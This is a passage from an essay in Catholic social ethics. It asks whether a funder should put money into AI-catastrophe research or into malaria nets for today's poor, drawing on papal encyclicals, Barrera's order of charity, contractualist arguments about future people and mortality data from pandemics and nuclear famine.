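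Theron Pummer tries to repair it in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (2024). He thinks the suffering in a future life gives us a reason not to create that life, and this reason can amount to a duty. The happiness in a life makes creating it permissible but not required. Parents may therefore have a child who will sometimes be unhappy, or decide not to. Without this permission, his view would forbid having children, because every life contains some suffering. The view can require us to leave future people a better quality of life rather than a worse one, even when our choice determines who they are. It also supports treating the woman under the dictatorship differently from the man who may never exist.

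Parfit thought it defensible to say that causing someone to exist can benefit her. But this does not give the man a complaint, because if he exists he has received the benefit, and if he doesn't, nobody has gone without it.

People can oppose extinction without counting the people who would never be born. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that some philosophers think humanity is valuable in itself and that we should conserve it as we might an ancient forest. This reason to prevent extinction need not become a trillion times stronger just because a trillion more people could be born.

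### Whose complaints count?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism makes the dispute more precise. It holds that an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only because of what it would do to them, and we must compare their objections one at a time instead of adding them up. This should appeal to Catholics who deny that the common good is a sum of individual goods. But a contractualist has to decide who is entitled to object.

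Finneron-Burns (2016), in *Contractualism and the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that we owe a justification for what we do to future people, but not to merely possible people. The girl in Kinshasa could reasonably reject a principle that let earlier generations ignore her poverty, but if humanity dies out before 2300, there will be no man to reject anything. In her thesis, *What we owe to future people*, Finneron-Burns also finds no plausible way to include future people in the imaginary agreement on which Rawls based his theory of justice. This makes it difficult to use Rawls's worst-off group to explain the option for the poor across generations.

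Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick both conclude that the loss of future lives is not part of what makes causing extinction wrong. A contractualist can still condemn causing extinction for the pain, early death and despair it would bring to people alive at the time. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in either philosopher's theory rules out an "existential" claim, a claim to be brought into existence.

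If possible people had a claim to be born, nearly all of those claims would go unmet however many children people had, because every combination of egg and sperm is a possible person. A defender might reply that a claim is violated only if someone could have met it. But a couple who stopped at two children could have met a possible third child's claim, and it seems absurd that they should have to justify themselves to that child.

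Floris (2026) takes a middle position in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, arguing that distant future people already have moral status as "expected persons", and with it at least some rights. This explains how someone today can act against the rights of people who will be born later, but it is harder to apply to extinction. If everyone died in 2100, the people we had expected in 2300 would never exist, and it is not clear whose rights the catastrophe would have violated.

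Curran argues that her objection to adding up tiny claims would still count against longtermism even if longtermists won this dispute. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she grants that future people have the same sort of complaints as people alive now, sets aside the non-identity problem, and assumes that the number of future people is fixed.

She also tries to answer the worry that her argument rules out preparing for natural disasters. In her example, a city of ten million people lies under a volcano that has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing everyone. An engineering project would remove the danger, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, but the same money could cure one dying man, Donald. His complaint is far stronger than any one resident's, yet most people think a government should protect the city.

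Curran replies that governments protect many places over many years. A long program of flood walls, evacuation plans and stronger buildings will almost certainly save somebody, so the government can justify it by pointing to the people who would otherwise die. We know that stronger buildings work and are unsure only when the earthquake will come. With catastrophic risks in the far future, she thinks, we are unsure whether our efforts will make any difference, and waiting longer does not remove that doubt. She admits that her reply is incomplete, because a program with a 70 percent chance of saving lives also seems worth having but is hard to justify under strict contractualism.

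Her distinction supports the claim of the girl in Kinshasa, who could benefit from a drainage system or a vaccine that is very likely to work. It could also support the claim of the woman under the dictatorship, but only if some measure would make the dictatorship much less likely. If the measure would reduce that probability by only one in 100,000, the woman would have almost no complaint against a funder who bought nets instead.

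### No vote, no voice and nothing to trade

The best argument for treating future people as poor comes from MacAskill, in a passage that The Conversation quotes in its review of his book. Future people can't vote, lobby or run for office, so politicians have little reason to consider them. They also can't bargain or trade with us, write articles, or march in the streets. MacAskill calls them "utterly disenfranchised". A Catholic reader should recognize this description, because Stephen Pope counts powerlessness as part of need, and Leo XIV began his exhortation on the poor with a community that had no influence.

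However, someone can be powerless over us without being poor. A billionaire's newborn daughter can't vote or bargain, but nobody thinks the option for the poor is about her. None of us could vote in 1800, and most people in rich countries now live far more comfortably than people did then. If the man of 2300 exists, he may be 20 times richer than the poorest people today. His lack of a voice is a good reason for someone to speak for him when a parliament decides where to bury nuclear waste, but not a reason to put him ahead of a child with malaria. MacAskill's argument is much stronger for the girl in Kinshasa, who has no voice now and will lack money and influence later.

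If the man never exists, the argument fails for a simpler reason. Poverty is a condition that someone suffers, and people who never exist suffer nothing. A totalist could object that a child who dies painlessly in her sleep also suffers nothing, yet her death is terrible. The objection is fair against a careless version of the reply, but the child had a life and death took the rest of it from her, while nobody has taken anything from a person who never existed. The totalist might then say that never existing is the most complete form of exclusion, but that could be true only if there were someone to exclude.

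### Dignity and people not yet conceived

Catholic teaching on human dignity suggests the same conclusion. *Magnifica Humanitas* (paragraphs 52 and 53) grounds a person's dignity in the fact that she exists and that God has willed, created and loved her. The girl in Kinshasa will clearly have this dignity once she exists. A decision made today can violate it then, just as broken glass can wound a child born long after someone dropped it. The man who never exists meets neither the condition of existing nor that of having been created.

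A believer could answer that God knows people before they are conceived, since God tells the prophet Jeremiah, "Before I formed you in the womb I knew you." But the verse is about someone God went on to create, and it doesn't imply that other people already exist before they are conceived. The Church's defense of unborn children doesn't imply this either, since it concerns children already conceived.

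Catholic practice suggests that possible people have no claim to exist. The Church honors priests, monks and nuns who choose to have no children, and it does not regard their vows as an injustice to the children they might have had. God's command in Genesis to be fruitful and multiply gives Christians a reason to want humanity to continue, but it is addressed to living people, and Christians have not traditionally treated it as a duty to the unconceived.

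Agius comes closest to disagreeing. He extends dignity to future generations because they too will be human, and he warns against policies that would rob them of "their legitimate right of existence". Taken literally, the phrase would favor the man of 2300. But he is writing about quick profits that destroy ecosystems, and he doesn't argue that anyone has a right to be conceived. It makes more sense to read him as defending people who will inherit a damaged Earth.

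Even if possible people had dignity, this would not make them poor, because rich people have the same dignity as everyone else. The option for the poor responds to the fact that some people lack what their dignity requires.

### Tyranny and extinction

The woman under the dictatorship does lack it, and she would count as poor even if the regime fed her well, because John Paul II treated the loss of basic rights as a form of poverty and the American bishops wanted poor people to take part in decisions. AI could also exclude people even if there were no dictator. If machines did all the work and a few families owned them, everyone else would live on whatever the owners chose to give them and could not strike in protest.

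Such a world could be unacceptable even if the people who created it had good intentions. An article in Prospect discusses MacAskill's fear of value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes permanent, and points out that we might lock in the wrong ones. Many people once saw nothing wrong with the slave trade. If they had been able to make their morality permanent, the people it harmed could never have corrected it.

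The non-identity problem also applies here, because a dictatorship lasting centuries would change who met whom. The woman of 2300 probably owes her existence to it, and if the funder's research prevented it, different people would live in her place. But an enslaved woman whose parents met on a plantation also owes her existence to slavery, and this gives her owner no defense. He wrongs her by how he treats her, even if she would otherwise never have existed. Preventing the dictatorship is therefore more like abolishing slavery than like rescuing the woman, since people abolished slavery partly so that nobody born later would have to live as a slave. The Vatican's 1986 instruction already calls for this kind of help in the form of structural changes in society. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, similarly find that justice, freedom and democracy conflict with longtermism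 less than they seem to, and that some political values may support it.

So the option for the poor applies differently to the two AI catastrophes that Greaves and MacAskill describe. If an AI system killed everyone, the option would apply to the poor people it killed, but not to the trillions of people who would then never be born. If a government or an AI system permanently subjugated humanity, the option would apply to every generation that had to live under it. A funder guided by the option would have more reason than a totalist to favor research on concentrated power over research that only prevents extinction.

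The numbers are still large. On the smaller population estimate, a dictatorship that lasted a million years would have 100 trillion victims, all of whom would exist. Reducing its probability by one in 100,000 would mean a billion fewer victims in expectation, the same number as in the original example. If the dictatorship had a 20 percent chance of collapsing in every century, the figure would fall to 500,000, as it does for extinction when the risk recurs. Still, a defender of the strict reading can't rely on the claim that possible people don't count alone, and must also explain why a tiny chance of preventing so much real oppression should not outweigh the nets.

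Counting future suffering but not missing lives also has the awkward implication that extinction might look like a way to end poverty, since a world without people has no poor. Pummer's view at least permits people to continue the species, because future happiness can justify creating lives despite the suffering in them. The option for the poor has a firmer answer, because Gutiérrez wanted longer and freer lives for people who die before their time.

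## What has Catholic teaching said when today's poor and future generations compete?

Since the 1960s, popes have discussed conflicts between the needs of today's poor and those of future generations, mostly in letters about economic development and the environment. In some passages they strongly favor people alive now, and in others they insist just as strongly on duties to future generations. Unlike the popes, the theologian Albino Barrera ranks the two claims, and he puts future generations last.

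### The poor who cannot wait

In *Laudato Si’* (2015), his encyclical on the environment, Pope Francis asks readers to remember today's poor as well as the poor of the future, because today's poor are people "whose life on this earth is brief and who cannot keep on waiting" (paragraph 162). This sentence, from a passage on justice between generations, is the most useful one for a defender of the present poor.

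This sounds less like a ranking in context, because Francis has just spent three paragraphs on people who will live later. He calls solidarity with them "not optional, but rather a basic question of justice", compares the environment to a loan that each generation must hand on, and warns that we can no longer meet predictions of doom with "irony or disdain". He then argues that people neglect future generations and today's excluded for much the same reason: they can't see past their own immediate interests. He is asking selfish readers to care about both groups, and he gives no direct advice to those who already do but can help only one. *Intergenerational and intragenerational solidarity*, Panchèvre's short guide to these paragraphs for a Catholic newspaper, also presents concern for today's poor as an addition to concern for the future.

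Francis ends the paragraph by quoting his predecessor, Benedict XVI, who wrote that "in addition to" fairness between generations, there is an urgent moral need for solidarity within the present one. The quotation comes from Benedict's message for the World Day of Peace in January 2010. *If You Want to Cultivate Peace, Protect Creation* (Benedict XVI, 2009) applies this need especially to relations between developing countries and highly industrialized ones. Benedict wanted a solidarity that "embraces time and space", and he gave neither precedence.

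Francis's reason for urgency is still a good one. If a government delays a clinic for twenty years to pay for a reservoir, it can build the clinic later, but that will be too late for a child who died in the meantime. Other people will have decades to help the girl in Kinshasa, while only people alive now can help today's child. This is a reason to help today's child first without valuing her life more than the girl's. But it applies only when help for the girl can wait. If preventing her neighborhood from flooding in the 2060s requires starting a sea wall this year, helping her is urgent too.

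Francis is also comparing today's poor with the poor of the future. On the usual assumptions, most of the people counted in the argument from future numbers would not be poor, and he does not mention them here. A defender of the strict reading could reasonably say that if today's poor have an urgent claim even beside the future poor, they have a stronger one beside people who will be comfortable. But that is an inference from the paragraph, and it leaves out how many comfortable people there might be and whether they would otherwise live at all.

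Elsewhere in the encyclical, Francis deals with the conflict mainly by asking who should pay. He objects to climate policies that would place the same burdens on poor countries as on industrialized ones, because "the poor end up paying the price". In paragraph 172 he writes that poor countries should give priority to ending extreme poverty and improving their people's social conditions. He says they should also move to cleaner energy, with money and technology from countries that grew rich by polluting. Francis therefore comes close to putting today's poor ahead of future generations in a poor country's budget, but he expects rich countries to pay for both.

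### Sacrificing people to the future

In *Deus Caritas Est*, an encyclical on Christian love, Benedict XVI (2005) harshly criticized neglecting the present for the sake of the future. He wrote that in a certain kind of politics "People of the present are sacrificed to the moloch of the future", referring to a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom worshippers sacrificed children. He added that this future was "at best doubtful" and that nobody makes the world more human "by refusing to act humanely here and now".

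Benedict was criticizing Marxism, and in particular what he called its theory of impoverishment. According to this theory, a person who feeds the hungry in an unjust society serves the injustice, because she makes the system slightly more tolerable, so the poor are less likely to rebel and the revolution comes later. On this view, a consistent revolutionary should oppose charity. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, which Benedict led at the time, had made a similar complaint in 1984 about postponing love of neighbor until after the revolution.

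If someone offered to hang free nets over every bed in Congo, the revolutionary in Benedict's example would have a reason to refuse, because healthier villagers might put up with more injustice. A longtermist funder would accept at once. She leaves children without nets because she has spent the money on something else. Their deaths contribute nothing to her plan, whereas the people in Benedict's image kill the child to obtain the god's favor.

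But two parts of the criticism do apply to the funder in the billion-dollar example. Benedict objected to the uncertainty of the promised future as well as to the means of reaching it, and she has only one chance in 100,000 of averting a catastrophe. A revolutionary would probably claim better odds. Benedict was also writing about refusals to help, and a parent whose child dies of malaria might not care much whether the donor thought the death useful or merely outweighed. The funder can reply that any choice she makes leaves somebody without help, but the revolutionary can't, because he refuses help he could give without giving anything up.

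The passage's scope is also limited because Benedict was describing how Catholic charitable organizations should behave. He said that their work begins as "the simple response to immediate needs and specific situations", like the Good Samaritan's, and that it must not depend on parties or ideologies. He assigned the task of building a just society mainly to lay people acting as citizens. He also said that organized charity needs "planning, foresight and cooperation", so he did not mean that charities should ignore the future. A Catholic aid agency that closed its malaria clinics to pay for AI research would be hard to defend on these terms. Benedict said much less about private foundations, and almost nothing about governments that fund both clinics and AI research.

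A few paragraphs later, Benedict XVI warns charity workers against "thinking that we alone are personally responsible for building a better world", because God governs the world. This may trouble longtermists more than his earlier point, since someone who believes that trillions of lives depend on her next grant has taken on immense responsibility. Benedict also sees the opposite danger, that people faced with enormous need will decide nothing they do matters and give up. He advises doing what one can with the strength one has, and a malaria nurse and an AI safety researcher could both claim to be doing that.

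Leo XIV (2026) brought this worry about sacrifice into the debate over technology in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum novarum*, the letter that began modern social doctrine. In paragraph 117 he criticizes transhumanist talk of "necessary sacrifices" that burden the most vulnerable. Transhumanism is the project of using technology to take human beings beyond their natural limits.

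Some transhumanists work on AI risk, but the two groups want different things from the next few decades. A transhumanist who is impatient for longer lives and better minds might tell workers who lose their livelihoods to machines that their loss is necessary for progress. Many AI safety researchers think this impatience is the danger, so they could quote Leo XIV against companies that build powerful systems too quickly. His criticism applies to longtermists when they describe present deaths as justified by a magnificent future. It applies most directly to the largest population estimates, which include conscious computer programs and a settled galaxy, and so depend on the kind of future transhumanists hope for. The estimate of 100 trillion people requires only that humanity stay on Earth for a million years, and a Catholic could hope for that without wanting to improve on human nature.

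The word "necessary" can also be challenged, because preventing an AI catastrophe does not require anybody to die of malaria. Rich countries could afford to prevent both. A funder who called the deaths necessary would be treating the amount other people give as fixed, when those people could choose to give more.

### What the living owe to later generations

Other papal texts stress duties to future generations. In *Populorum progressio*, his 1967 encyclical on the development of peoples, Paul VI wrote that "We are the heirs of earlier generations", that we also benefit from the work of people alive now, and that we therefore have an obligation to everyone. He concluded that we can't disregard the welfare of those who will come after us "to increase the human family".

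In that last phrase, Paul VI only describes what later generations will do when they arrive. He was concerned with their welfare and did not say, as a longtermist might infer, that the living must make sure there are many of them. He also argues from inheritance rather than from numbers. Someone who inherits a farm in good condition has a duty not to ruin it for the next heir, and that duty is much the same whether she has two grandchildren or twenty. An argument of this kind more easily supports a duty not to damage what we pass on than a duty to spend everything we have on making the line of heirs as long as possible.

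Paul VI included the duty to people not yet born in an encyclical about people trying to escape hunger, disease and ignorance, and he evidently saw no conflict between the two concerns. Benedict XVI quoted the passage in his peace message, a few sentences before the line about today's poor who can't keep waiting, which Francis later borrowed for *Laudato si'*. So that line belongs to a tradition that started with a duty to future generations.

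In *Caritas in Veritate*, an encyclical on development in a global economy, Benedict XVI (2009) wrote that people who use the environment have duties to the poor, to later generations and to all of humanity. He did not rank the three groups. In the next two paragraphs he mentioned the effect of energy policy on young people in poorer nations, who belong to more than one of the groups, and described a "grave duty" to leave later generations an earth they can inhabit worthily. He also wanted poor countries to take part in the planning.

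Three paragraphs after the list, Benedict sounded much closer to longtermism. He said the Church has to defend earth, water and air, but "She must above all protect mankind from self-destruction." This ranks human survival above the natural environment but doesn't compare it with relief of the poor. Supporters of AI risk work could easily quote it as a papal order of priorities without noting that limit. Benedict next discussed what he called human ecology, the moral conditions of life in society, and then abortion, embryo research and the family. In the peace message, he repeated the phrase about self-destruction soon after warning that nuclear weapons by their presence alone threaten "the life of the planet". So he was thinking of physical destruction at least some of the time, but he didn't say how much anyone should give up to make it less likely.

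In that message he also gave longtermists a useful definition of prudence, as the virtue we use to judge "what needs to be done today in view of what might happen tomorrow". Because he wrote "might", the definition allows a prudent person to act against a danger she isn't sure of. But it also covers near-term risks, such as a child catching malaria next month.

Francis (2013) offered the principle that "time is greater than space" in *Evangelii Gaudium*, the exhortation that set out the program of his papacy. He used "space" to mean roughly the positions and quick results that a person can hold on to now, and "time" to mean the slow processes that other people will finish. In paragraphs 222 to 225, he advised Christians to work patiently, without obsessing over immediate results, and to start things that will bear fruit later. A diplomat following this advice would spend ten years building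 trust between two armed groups rather than stage a signing ceremony for the cameras.

This principle counts against a donor who wants every dollar to show measurable results by the end of the year. But it supports slow work against poverty as much as AI research, and Francis placed it shortly after a long discussion of including the poor in society. When he used it again two years later in *Laudato Si’*, he contrasted the long view with the short-term growth that politicians pursue to please voters and consumers, not with feeding people.

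Francis came closer to a real conflict in paragraph 181 of that encyclical. He noted that environmental policies cost money immediately and may show no results before the next election, so governments will be reluctant to act, "all the more when urgent needs must be met". But he praised politicians who take on these costs anyway, writing that they will leave behind "a testimony of selfless responsibility". This is hard to reconcile with reading paragraph 162 to mean that every urgent need must be met before anyone spends money on the future. The urgent needs in paragraph 181 could include those of poor people, although he didn't specify whose they are.

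The paragraphs of *Magnifica Humanitas* that bear most directly on the two claims (67, 75–76 and 83–84) do not put today's poor ahead of future generations either. In paragraph 213, Leo XIV turns to our place in time by quoting Gandalf from J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. Gandalf says that it is not our part to master all the tides of the world, but that we should do what we can for the years in which we live, so that those who come after may have clean earth to till.

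In the quotation, Gandalf tells his listeners to serve their own time, and in the novel he adds that the weather later people will have is "not ours to rule". This seems to favor bed nets over the plans of a funder who claims to be steering the next million years. But Gandalf also gives the good of later people as a reason for serving the present, and clearing away an evil like malaria would be a fair example of leaving them clean earth. In the same scene, he is persuading a small army to march toward almost certain defeat, because the march slightly improves the odds of destroying an enemy who would otherwise dominate the world, perhaps forever. For Gandalf, then, serving one's own time can include a long-shot attempt to prevent a permanent tyranny, provided that the danger has arrived in that time.

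### Barrera's ranking

Barrera is more willing to choose between today's poor and future generations. His argument in *Catholic Social Thought’s Order of Charity and Balancing Clashing Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) starts from a June 2023 meeting in Paris, where world leaders discussed how to share the cost of slowing climate change. They made no significant new financial commitments and looked to the World Bank to do more, which left development institutions to divide roughly the same money between climate and poverty. Barrera gives the example of a finance minister in a poor country who can either subsidize health care and fuel for the poor or build a sea wall or a solar grid. He thinks more of the destitute will die if money moves from poverty relief to climate mitigation. He adds that much of the mitigation money would go to middle-income countries to clean up their power grids,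 so the poorest would lose poverty relief and also miss out on much of the climate spending.

He describes the common good as a set of relationships that a community has to keep in order, and he ranks the claims that arise from them. The marginalized come first, until they have enough to take part in the community like everyone else. Other living people come second, and future generations, together with care for the earth, come third. Poverty relief therefore outranks climate mitigation when there isn't enough money for both.

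Barrera gives several reasons for putting the marginalized first. He understands the option for the poor to mean that the duty to help grows with the need. Christian moral thought has also long held that matters of life and death come before everything else. Medieval theologians taught that in an emergency private property becomes common in use, so a starving man may take bread without stealing it. Barrera adds that every person has a dignity that severe poverty puts at risk. Finally, he arranges human rights in three circles. Personal rights, such as the right to life, are at the center. Around them are social rights to things like food and medical care, which protect the personal rights, and the outer circle contains the public programs that put the social rights into practice. The outer rights exist to serve the inner ones, and a person must be alive to benefit from any of them. On this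 basis he puts hunger, health and clean water ahead of goals such as education and employment.

He believes secular philosophy leads to the same conclusion, and cites Kant's duty to help people in need and Peter Singer's argument that we must rescue others when we can do so easily. Most of his authorities agree that society should let nobody sink below some floor. They support helping the poor before the comfortable, but not obviously the living poor before the future poor, who could also sink below that floor.

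For that step Barrera relies on the order of charity, the traditional Catholic account of whom a person should help first. He borrows a dilemma from the philosopher A. C. Ewing, who asked whether parents should pay for their child's university education or send the money to people dying in a famine. In Barrera's account, parents have strong duties to their own child, but only until the child has enough, and then their responsibility must widen to include strangers. He applies the same pattern to time, treating the present generation as the family and future generations as the strangers. Once people now living have enough, their responsibility widens to include people who will live later.

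Barrera's exception for life-threatening needs works against his ranking. He says that such a need suspends the order of charity, which is why the famine victims can come before the university fees. If future people are like strangers, a danger to their lives should move them up the order in the same way. The survival of people in the 2060s would then come before university places for people today, even though Barrera puts education for the general population in his second step and climate action in his third. The exception doesn't move future people ahead of a child at risk of malaria, because her life is in danger too.

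Barrera's ranking also depends on knowing when people have enough, which he admits nobody has measured. He notes that basic needs vary from place to place and grow over time, and that Finland now treats broadband access as a legal right. If the standard keeps rising as countries grow richer, future generations may never get their turn. He wants economists and statisticians to define two thresholds, one for when the marginalized have enough and one for when the whole present generation does.

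Barrera also makes a larger concession, that in both theory and practice communities serve all three groups at the same time. A rich country pays for food aid, public schools and nature reserves in one budget, and he doesn't propose that it close the schools until hunger ends. His view therefore avoids the worst consequences of lexical priority, such as abandoning the Dutch dikes. But he denies that dividing the money removes the conflict. Every dollar spent on climate mitigation is one that a destitute family doesn't get, and he complains that this cost is "often unseen or unacknowledged". So the concession doesn't help a funder who has already supported both causes and is deciding where to send her next billion dollars, which is the kind of decision he means his ranking to guide.

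His conclusion has less authority than his confident tone suggests. He is a scholar interpreting social doctrine, and none of the popes he draws on has issued a three-step ranking. His ranking fits best with what Francis wrote about poor countries' own priorities, and the finance minister in the scholar's example works for one of those countries. A foundation in San Francisco is in a position closer to that of the rich countries that Francis expected to pay for both poverty relief and clean energy at the same time.

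### Climate work that helps the poor

The obvious reply to Barrera is that slowing climate change also relieves poverty. Drought, floods and storms do the most damage to people with no savings and weak houses. The economist Hans Peter Lankes and his colleagues argued in 2024 that climate action and poverty reduction support each other and belong together. Barrera himself cites the typhoon that devastated part of the Philippines in 2013 as an example of how extreme weather harms the poor.

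Barrera accepts the evidence but gives three answers. Mitigation is a roundabout way to help, since a solar plant built in one country today reduces storm damage in another decades later. A dollar of direct relief therefore does more for the poor "at this time". Mitigation also works only if many countries take part. If one country cuts its emissions and the rest do not, its poor citizens bear the cost and still face the storms, but a clinic treats patients whether or not the neighboring country builds one.

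These answers are plausible, but they change the reason for the ranking. Barrera now puts climate work third because it does less for the poor per dollar, rather than because it serves future generations. That is a factual claim, and it could be false for a particular project. A cheap sea wall that protects a crowded slum might save more poor people than a badly run fuel subsidy. He seems to recognize this, because he asks researchers to choose a country and compare what the World Bank's most urgent climate projects there would do for the poor with what schools and clinics would do. This approach ranks projects by their effect on the poorest people, regardless of whether they count as climate work.

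AI research can enter the first step in the same way, if it does enough for poor people who are now alive. In the cautious version of the billion-dollar example, it saves 80,000 present lives in expectation, while nets save 200,000. More favorable assumptions raise the figure for AI research to 800,000. But only about one person in ten lives in extreme poverty, so about 80,000 of those saved would be extremely poor, and nets would still save more than twice as many extremely poor people. If Barrera's first step is for the poor as such, even the favorable estimate isn't enough for AI research to enter it.

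His principle about life and death gives a different answer. The starving man may take the bread because he is starving, whether or not he was poor the year before. If the first step is for anyone whose life is in danger, all 800,000 people count, and the research ranks higher. Barrera never had to choose between these versions, because the people who die of hunger and untreated disease are nearly always poor. An AI catastrophe would kill poor and rich alike, so the two versions give different answers about it.

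### From climate change to AI

None of these writers weighs human extinction against present poverty, and none says that the claim of future generations grows with the number of people in them. When popes discuss what the living owe to later generations, they generally assume those generations will exist and ask what kind of earth they will inherit. Benedict XVI discusses population size in *Caritas in Veritate*, but as a matter of national welfare. He denies that population growth is the main cause of poverty and worries that falling birth rates will leave rich countries with too few workers and a strained welfare system. He doesn't treat the people who are never born as victims. Applying these texts to the argument from future numbers therefore extends them to a question they don't address.

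Climate change is the most natural comparison for extending Catholic teaching to extinction risk, but Barrera's ranking fits most climate damage better than it fits extinction. He serves future generations last, which assumes that they will still exist. For most climate damage, this is reasonable. If the world spends the next ten years on poverty and then turns to emissions, it will be hotter than it needed to be and some of the harm will be permanent, but people will still be around to adapt and receive help. If humanity dies out in those ten years, nobody can make up for the delay. A rule about whom to serve first is poorly suited to a danger that could kill everyone, including the people it ranks first.

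That doesn't show that the danger should come before everything else. The chance that one grant prevents extinction is tiny, while the child without a net faces a measured danger. The evidence for AI risk is also much weaker than the evidence for climate change. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide and rising seas, whereas estimates of AI risk are mostly expert opinion. Francis cited a "very solid scientific consensus" on climate change, and a Catholic who argues for the same urgency about AI has no such consensus to cite.

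Timing makes the comparison more favorable to AI work. Barrera calls mitigation roundabout partly because its benefits arrive so late. The expert estimates of AI catastrophe that longtermists cite cover this century, and a child who is five now would be 79 in 2100. Preventing a catastrophe in the 2040s would therefore help the present generation as well as later ones. If the danger is that near, the funder also can't leave it to people with more time. This timing weakens the claim that AI research belongs in Barrera's third step, but it doesn't strengthen the argument based on the trillions of people who might live after today's children.

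Barrera's point about needing everyone's cooperation applies only partly to AI. A single safety technique could spread quickly if every company adopted it, so one donor might achieve more than one country can by cutting its emissions. But if a single careless company could cause the catastrophe, the others' caution might accomplish nothing, and the poor would have given up their nets for no benefit. How serious this problem is depends on how many organizations can build dangerous systems and whether governments can restrain them.

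*Laudato si'* does address irreversible harm. In paragraph 186 Francis adopts the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. He adds that if objective information suggests a project may cause such damage, those in charge should halt or modify it, and its supporters have to show that it is safe. He defends this as a protection for vulnerable people, who often can't gather the evidence they need to defend themselves. For example, a village downstream from a proposed chemical plant shouldn't have to prove that the plant will poison its water.

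Applied to AI, this supports making developers slow down until they can show that their systems won't cause a catastrophe. It offers much less support for spending a billion dollars on research instead of bed nets. A rule that halts a dangerous project takes nothing from a malaria program, and it mainly burdens the people who wanted to build the project. Francis's version also refers to cost-effective measures, and he says elsewhere that decisions about environmental risks require comparing the risks and benefits of the alternatives. A funder who followed him would therefore have to consider what else the money could do.

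Benedict XVI wrote that the costs of using up shared resources should be "fully borne by those who incur them", and not by other peoples or future generations. He meant pollution, but AI companies that expose everyone to a risk to make money are in a similar position to a factory that dumps waste in a river. On this principle, the companies and their investors should pay for safety research, and a donor's billion could go to Congo. If they don't pay enough, the donor still has to decide whether to cover the shortfall in the meantime.

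## What do today's poor stand to lose or gain from work on AI risk?

The billion-dollar example weighs a child in a Congolese village against people who may live in a million years. But an AI catastrophe in the next few decades could kill the child too. If work on AI risk protects her well enough, a funder could choose it for her sake, and the two principles would rarely conflict in practice. Whether this holds depends on who would die in a catastrophe and how soon one could come. It also depends on what poor countries would lose from caution about AI, and on where the money would otherwise go.

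### Who dies in a global catastrophe

The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 is good evidence that a worldwide disaster doesn't hurt everyone equally. In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, Murray, Lopez, Chin and colleagues (2006) calculated how many more people than usual died in each country with reliable death records. The rate varied more than 30-fold, and income per person explained much of the difference. They estimated that a similar virus in 2004 would have killed about 62 million people, 96 percent of them in the developing world. Roughly four in five people lived there, so a person there would have been about six times as likely to die as someone in a rich country.

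*Major Issues and Challenges of Influenza Pandemic Preparedness in Developing Countries* lists some likely reasons, most of which are part of poverty itself: too few doctors, weak public health systems, crowded housing, poor nutrition and other illnesses.

The 96 percent may be a little high. According to *Study*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson thought the model was rather optimistic about rich countries because it predicted a death rate there only a third as high as in 1918. But if three times as many people died in rich countries as predicted, 89 percent of the victims would still live in poorer ones. A better reason for caution is that income doesn't explain everything. *Severe mortality impact of the 1957 influenza pandemic in Chile* reports a 70-fold difference in mortality between countries, and measures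 of development accounted for only 35 to 77 percent of the variation. Chile fared worst, though it was far from the poorest country.

Famine after a nuclear war would follow a more complicated pattern. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the Earth for about a decade. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites a projection that between 260 million and 5.3 billion people could lack enough food two years after a nuclear war. The low figure is for a limited war between India and Pakistan, and the high one is for a war between the United States and Russia.

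The cold would damage harvests most in the north, where many rich countries are. After one of the smaller wars in that projection, with no international trade and farmers feeding their animals as usual, Russia would lose 62 percent of its food calories and the United States 46 percent. India would lose only 5 percent, despite having fought in the war. On these figures alone, nuclear winter would seem to hurt rich countries more than poor ones.

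Rich countries have far more to fall back on, though. The United States could make up almost the whole loss in that scenario by giving people half the grain it feeds to livestock. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines a harsher case, in which nobody can grow any crops, and notes that the United States stores much more food per person than most countries and has the industry to start making food without farms. A poor country that imports its grain has neither advantage. If exporters stopped selling, much of Africa and the Middle East would go hungry, even if their own crops were unharmed.

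How food is shared could matter as much as how much is grown. In a larger war between India and Pakistan, about 2.5 billion people could be left without food. The world would still produce enough for everyone if people ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared the food equally. But equal sharing is unlikely, given that in 2020 more than 700 million people were undernourished even though farmers grew more than enough for everyone. After a war, those same people would be bidding against Europeans for much less grain.

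### From influenza and famine to AI

AI could cause disasters of both kinds. A terrorist might use an AI model to help design a virus, or an error in an automated warning system might start a war. The evidence applies fairly well to these cases, because the harm would still depend on hospitals and food markets. It applies less well to an engineered virus that killed nearly everyone it infected, since good hospitals could do little against it.

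Human extinction wouldn't kill the poor disproportionately. An influenza pandemic that kills 1 percent of humanity can kill mostly poor people, but a catastrophe that kills everyone can't. About one person in ten lives in extreme poverty, so about one in ten of those killed by extinction would be extremely poor. The more people a catastrophe kills, the closer the poor's share of the deaths must come to their share of the population.

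The fact that disasters hit the poor hardest is a reason to prevent catastrophes that kill millions, but only a weak reason to give special attention to those that would kill everyone. The argument from the number of future people gives more weight to extinction, since humanity would probably recover from smaller catastrophes. A funder who cared about both the poor and future people could pay for work that helps in either case, such as early detection of new viruses. But influenza deaths in Africa would be the wrong evidence for funding research that mattered only for extinction.

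An AI takeover that left many people alive is the hardest case to judge, because nothing like it has happened. The poor might suffer most, as they usually do, since they have little savings and little influence over whoever is in charge. But a family that grows its own food and has never had electricity might outlast a family in Toronto if the power grid failed.

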